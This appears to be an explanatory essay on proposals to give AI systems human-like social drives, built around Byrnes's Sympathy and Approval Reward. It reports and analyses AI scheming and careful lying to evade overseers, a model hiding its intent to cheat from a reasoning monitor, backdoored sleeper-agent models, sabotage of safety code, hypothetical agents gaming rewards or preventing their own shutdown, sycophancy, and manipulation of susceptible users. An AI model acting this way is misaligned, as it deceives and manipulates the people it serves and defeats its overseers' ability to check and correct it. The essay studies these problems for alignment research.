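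Another argument for concern is that an agent may have desires if it keeps pursuing a goal and finds new routes when someone blocks it, and that frustrating those desires harms it even if it feels nothing. Others answer that nothing can go well or badly for a being that feels nothing, however persistently it acts. We can't settle this disagreement by pointing out that people say such agents "want" things. In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Cheung recommends using human words for AI agents in a weak sense, to predict what they will do, without treating them as human in every respect. In that sense, we can say that the boat in the lagoon wanted points without implying that it had interests.

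The second view seems more plausible for simple agents such as the boat, since the first would imply that very crude programs have moral claims. For more complex machines, the question is open, and the answer can't depend on reward alone, because a language model usually receives reward signals only during training, not during use.

Designers who copy the brain more closely will have more reason to worry about the machine's welfare. The neurons that drive isolated mice to seek company appear to work by making isolation unpleasant. A machine with a faithful copy of that circuit might have a reason to seek people out, and its owners would have to consider whether it was acceptable to leave it switched on with no one around.

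## Proposals to give AI social drives

Rewards for curiosity and competence can make a machine capable, but they give it no reason to care what happens to anyone. A curious household robot might take away a toddler's blanket to see how she reacted, and repeat this until it could predict her crying. Byrnes notes in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that a curiosity reward makes alignment harder.

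Understanding what people want doesn't give an AI a reason to care about it. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes imagines someone watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queuing is how to get it. This is useful if the observer likes ice cream, but it doesn't make the observer care what Ahmed wants. Most people also feel a slight urge to do what Ahmed does, especially if they admire him, and Byrnes attributes this to innate social rewards. Designers who want a machine to care about people therefore need to find a reward that has the same effect.

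### Pointing at a friend's suffering

A programmer can easily reward a robot for keeping its battery charged, because a sensor measures the charge. But no sensor can detect that a friend is suffering, and the programmer can't know in advance which of the robot's learned connections will represent it. The same problem arises for genes, as with the scientist's shame in front of her colleague. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

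His solution relies on the learned predictors he calls Thought Assessors, and it starts from an overlap. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he points out that the idea of someone else being punched in the stomach shares some neurons with the idea of being punched oneself. A learned predictor that makes a person cringe at the second idea will therefore respond weakly to the first. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) builds this into a fuller mechanism:

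1. Inborn detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and touch, and switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about a person".
2. A learned predictor picks up which thoughts accompany that signal, so that the thought of an absent friend can later switch it on too.
3. Other predictors learn which of a woman's thoughts go with her own pleasure or pain. They learn only while she is attending to her own body.
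4. When the person signal comes on, her attention leaves her body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling she has in mind at that moment is probably the other person's, so the predictors that learned from her pain now respond to his.
5. An inborn circuit receives both signals. It can then react to his pain without containing any concept of him.

The circuit's reaction also depends on whether she regards him as a friend or an enemy, and on how much is at stake for her in dealing with him. Byrnes describes this with diagrams, but it comes to roughly:

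reward = friendliness × importance × how the other person seems to feel

| Situation | Friendliness | Importance | Seems to feel | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A friend is in pain | +1 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| A well-liked boss is pleased | +1 | 2 | +3 | +6 |
| A rival is in pain | −1 | 1 | −5 | +5 |
| A stranger who seems not to matter is in pain | +1 | 0.1 | −5 | −0.5 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how one circuit could produce both compassion and spite.

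Restricting when the predictors learn keeps them from unlearning a response whenever its cause is out of sight. If someone saw a large spider and shut her eyes, and her brain learned from the empty view that she was safe, she would soon deal with spiders by not looking at them. In the same way, she would learn that a friend's suffering stops mattering once he leaves the room. Byrnes's predictors keep responding in the friend's absence but don't learn from it. Similarly, the simulated learner kept its internal approval after its caregiver left.

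Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the learned predictors, but calls the compassion circuit much more speculative. Nobody has found the neurons that would represent friend and enemy. He cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they were friendly with. He concedes that a simpler rule could explain such behaviour. For example, rats might just like the squeak of a happy rat.

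### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output according to what the other person is thinking about. Sympathy Reward is pleasure at seeing a friend happy and displeasure at seeing him suffer. Approval Reward, the subject of *Social drives 2* (2025), is the same response when the friend's feelings are about oneself.

The same circuit can produce both a desire for approval and a desire for others to be happy, depending on when it fires. Eye contact strongly activates the brainstem detectors, and people who make eye contact are usually thinking about the person they are looking at. Someone whose circuit fires mostly during eye contact therefore learns to want people to be pleased with her, while someone whose circuit also fires when she sees people across the street learns to want them to be happy. This would explain why some people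 crave admiration without being especially compassionate. Toddlers begin to show concern and a wish for approval at roughly similar ages, which fits a shared circuit but would also fit two circuits that mature together.

Byrnes thinks a machine would need both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. With Sympathy Reward alone, a powerful AI might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip, because that would produce the most pleasure. People mostly don't want to do this to one another, which he attributes to Approval Reward, because it makes them respect others' wishes and follow shared norms. Approval Reward also works in private, since people can get a little of it by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, and he identifies the result with pride.

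Pride matters to his proposal because it is hard to satisfy by cheating. An AI that wanted people to admire it could brainwash them. Someone who wants to live up to a cartoon hero can't brainwash the hero, because the hero doesn't exist, so she has to act in ways the hero would approve of. But this works only if she is honest with herself about what the hero would approve of, and people are good at imagining that those they admire would excuse their behavior.

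The two rewards also have to be in balance. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that a very strong Sympathy Reward would override everything else and a very weak one would do nothing, so some setting in between should work. This doesn't follow, because an agent could go straight from ignoring people to drugging them as the strength increases. Human beings are better evidence that a workable setting exists, though only for human brains with human amounts of power.

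### Rewarding behaviour or thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Game scores and ratings of a chatbot's answers are examples. In his theory, human social rewards also depend on what a person is thinking. He argues that behaviorist rewards will eventually produce AI that schemes, meaning it acts cooperatively while looking for chances to escape control. His reason is that such rewards penalize an AI for getting caught lying rather than for lying itself.

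Suppose an agent earns 1 point for an honest answer, 2 for a lie that works and −10 for a lie that its overseer detects.

| Choice | Chance of detection | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest answer | None | 1 |
| Clumsy lie | 90% | −8.8 |
| Careful lie | 1% | 1.9 |

Training will encourage the agent to lie carefully rather than clumsily. Setting traps may not help, because the agent can learn to recognise them. Byrnes compares the agent to a prisoner who has been caught and punished for several escape attempts. The punishments haven't taught him to dislike escaping, so if a riot leaves the gates open and a bus waiting outside, he will leave.

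A reward that also depended on the agent's thoughts could change which option scores higher. If the agent lost 2 points just for planning a lie, as a person might feel shame, the careful lie would average −0.1 points, and honesty would score higher even if there were no chance of detection.

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the overseer doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit it. The example supports him, since lying stops benefiting the agent once the overseer catches more than about one in twelve of its best lies. Byrnes softened that part of his essay and replied that his claim was about what the AI would want if it were sure of getting away with it. Similarly, a child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to go to outer space, even though his parents can easily stop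 him.

Shah also objected that training rewards an agent only for what happens within a limited time, so it does little to teach the agent schemes whose benefits come later. Byrnes answered that his ten-year-old son has a thirty-year career plan. This example shows that a learner can plan beyond the period in which it has been rewarded, but it does not show that an AI trained on short tasks will do so.

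Another commenter asked why an agent couldn't also fake the inner signs of sincerity that a thought-based reward is based on. Byrnes partly agreed, and there is now evidence that this can happen. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and penalised it when a second model detected an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. After enough training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down the intention. Written reasoning is a form of output, so a reward based on the network's internal activity might be harder to game, but an agent under strong pressure to look sincere would still have an incentive to fake the signs.

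### What language models show so far

Developers have trained language models on human ratings for years without making them want to seize power. Byrnes says this is because most of the models' abilities come from imitating human writing, and reinforcement learning contributes only a little. He expects the danger to grow as reinforcement learning contributes more. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that signs of motives resembling a desire for reward are starting to appear. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, training on more varied tasks makes reasoning about reward more likely to prevail over habits that happen to earn it.

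In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to misbehave whenever it saw a certain trigger. They then penalised it for misbehaving on other prompts that provoked the same behaviour. The model became better at recognising the real trigger and kept misbehaving when it appeared. This is what Byrnes predicts for traps, though the researchers had planted the bad behaviour themselves.

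The other experiment counts partly against Byrnes. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. It then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. But when the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much and the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was the same in both cases, so the reward function alone did not determine how much the model misbehaved outside the programming tasks. An imperfect reward on behaviour can teach an agent to evade its overseer, but Byrnes has not shown that this is inevitable.

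### Rewards from the user's life

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made a different proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable facts about the world, such as exam results, profits or carbon dioxide levels. A neural network would select and combine these measurements to suit the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might base the reward on heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The user would also report how satisfied she was, and the network would use her feedback to adjust the combination.

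In his reply, Byrnes lists ways to earn these rewards without helping anyone. An agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force her to exercise and stop her from switching the agent off. If it were rewarded for her Spanish exam results, it could bribe the examiner. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a more general form of the problem: reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. Step counts belong to the second group, since almost nobody wants steps for their own sake.

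Silver and Sutton rely on the user's feedback to correct such mistakes. In a podcast interview, Silver discussed the well-known example of an AI that covers the world in paperclips. He suggested that an agent that understood human distress would change course once the paperclips began to upset people, though he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes objects that a capable agent could also control the feedback, by threatening the user or altering what makes her happy. Adjusting the mixture of rewards doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous.

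This problem is more serious when the agent is more powerful. If an agent puts a user's step counter on a paint shaker to raise the count, she will complain and the designers can quickly fix the reward. They can't rely on such complaints if the agent can foresee and prevent them. Byrnes acknowledges that Approval Reward has a similar weakness. He expects an AI that wants immediate approval to flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval to brainwash them.

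### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made the best-known appeal for a social drive. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that people would not be able to stay in control of machines much smarter than themselves by dominating them. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted researchers to give AI something like maternal instincts, though he said he did not know how to do this technically.

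Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that she disagreed with this framing and preferred AI that protects people's dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, argued for building cooperative relationships between people and AI instead of trying to instil human values. Yann LeCun was more sympathetic and said he had long proposed something similar, an AI whose fixed objectives would include empathy and submission to humans.

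Research on mice gives Hinton some support, because a small inborn circuit can evidently turn an animal from attacking the young to caring for them. In 2014 Zheng Wu and colleagues in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that are needed for normal parenting. Male mice without pups of their own often attack pups, but when the researchers activated these neurons, the males groomed the pups instead.

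But a baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can get her out of bed at night, but it can't stop her from moving to another city, and she decides what is good for it. Li worries about this because adults treated like that would lose much of their say over their own lives. Mothers also favour their own children, so an AI with a maternal attachment to its user might treat everyone else much as the simulated assistants treated bystanders.

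### Sharing another's hunger

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested a simpler social drive in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). Their simulated agents had a bodily need, such as food, and earned reward for keeping it satisfied. Some agents could observe how hungry their partner was. Others were coupled to the partner, so the partner's hunger changed their own internal state. Across three simple environments, agents learned to help only if they were coupled. Knowing that the partner was hungry was not enough, which is also the point of Byrnes's story about Ahmed.

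A simple version of the idea is:

felt need = own need + weight × partner's need

As with the isolated mice, the reward is the fall in this need.

Suppose an agent can eat a piece of food, reducing its own need by 1 unit, or give it to a starving partner, reducing the partner's need by 4. If the agent's reward gives the partner's need a weight of zero, eating earns 1 and giving earns nothing. With a weight of one half, giving earns 2, so the agent gives the food away. It prefers giving whenever the weight is above one quarter.

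The experiment shows that a shared need can produce help without any reward for helping itself. However, Yoshida and Man avoided the hardest part of the problem by connecting the partner's hunger directly to the agent, which had no way to break the connection. A hospital robot would have to infer a patient's pain from her face and voice. It could then lower its felt need by turning off its camera, or by sedating her so that she looked comfortable.

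### Favouritism and spite

In Byrnes's account, Sympathy Reward makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and people often escape the unpleasantness by looking away or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, doesn't matter or is really fine. He thinks the puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend, and suggests that Approval Reward is part of the answer, since people like to think of themselves as compassionate. Independently of Byrnes, Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues report in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* that hostile emotions can promote the dehumanisation of other groups.

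An AI's sympathy could also extend too far. A machine that responded to anything with a face might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune its detectors to people and rely on people's concern for animals to protect them. Many people would object to this favouritism, because the animals people care least about would get the least protection.

He would leave out the rewards that make people pick fights and enjoy an enemy's suffering, by never letting friendliness fall below zero in the formula. A commenter on *Social drives 1* pointed out that human enmity may be less simple than the formula suggests, since people can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still opposing his side.

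Removing spite could also remove a useful motive for enforcing norms. A commenter on *Social drives 2* asked how a wish for approval could lead people to punish norm-breakers if nobody had yet seen such punishment win approval. Byrnes answered that such punishment probably starts with anger at people who get in one's way, and that others then learn to read the anger as a sign of what the angry person values. If so, an AI without spite might follow norms but have little urge to enforce them, which is probably an advantage in a machine with a great deal of power.

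### Flattery in people and language models

The wish for approval makes people helpful, but it also leads them to claim credit they haven't earned and tell the boss what he wants to hear. Similarly, language models trained on human ratings tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

A slight bias in the ratings can make a model much more likely to flatter. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an equally good frank one 55% of the time. In the standard method, the flattering answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.2/β), where β sets how strongly the model is held to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a model that flattered 20% of the time would now do so about 65% of the time. Itai Shapira and colleagues analysed this kind of amplification in *How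 RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) and found that rewards often favoured agreement in their experiments.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too flattering. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

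Users have trouble correcting sycophancy because they like it. A 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with about 2,400 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict trusted the model more, became more convinced that they were right, and were less willing to make amends.

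In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. An overseer who sampled a few conversations would probably have missed the manipulation.

These models are the closest thing to Byrnes's Approval Reward that anyone has built on a large scale, but they don't have it, because their training rewards what they write and not what they imagine people think of them. They also show how easily a reward for approval becomes a reward for pleasing people.

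### Pride in being right

Byrnes proposes making an AI proud of its honesty. He says a man might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine, comes to admire others who love it, and wants to be like them. Relying on others' admiration is risky for an AI because seeming honest wins as much approval as being honest and is easier to learn. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from the AI's own likes and dislikes, which he hopes would produce a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". He would make the AI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things, so that it might come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth.

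He would ask this AI to work out how the world could protect itself from dangerous AI and explain the options to people. He admits that the idea comes largely from his own temperament. He is also unsure how enjoyment of a subject turns into pride in it, and many people who love understanding things are willing to lie. He says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but considers the alternatives worse. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* (2025), he had already expressed strong concerns that Approval Reward would not work on a human-level AI.

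### What would have to be built

Companies already train language models on human approval, and in small simulations, giving agents shared needs has led them to help others. Hinton has not specified a reward function for maternal instincts. Byrnes has described a mechanism, but he designed it for a kind of brain-like AI that doesn't exist yet, and no published experiment appears to have tested an agent with his full circuit.

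Engineers can already build detectors for faces and speech, and could use them to choose whose approval an AI cares about. It is much harder to find the AI's concepts of human feelings and connect them to the reward. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch a lot of video of people and then searching its network for those concepts. But in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he warns that the search might have to cover millions of concepts, which would keep changing as the AI learned.

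Designers would also have to decide when the connection should stop learning. If it keeps learning from human labels, a clever AI may find and exploit situations where the labels are wrong. If it stops, the AI's idea of suffering will stay fixed while the AI encounters people and technologies that the labellers did not anticipate. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and has not found an alternative.

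Researchers could study part of this now in small simulations. One commenter on *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* suggested training a simple agent to use some information but ignore other information that would let it cheat. A programming agent would be in a similar position if it saw the tests it had to pass. Researchers could then vary how much the reward depended on the agent's internal activity and see which settings delayed or prevented cheating.
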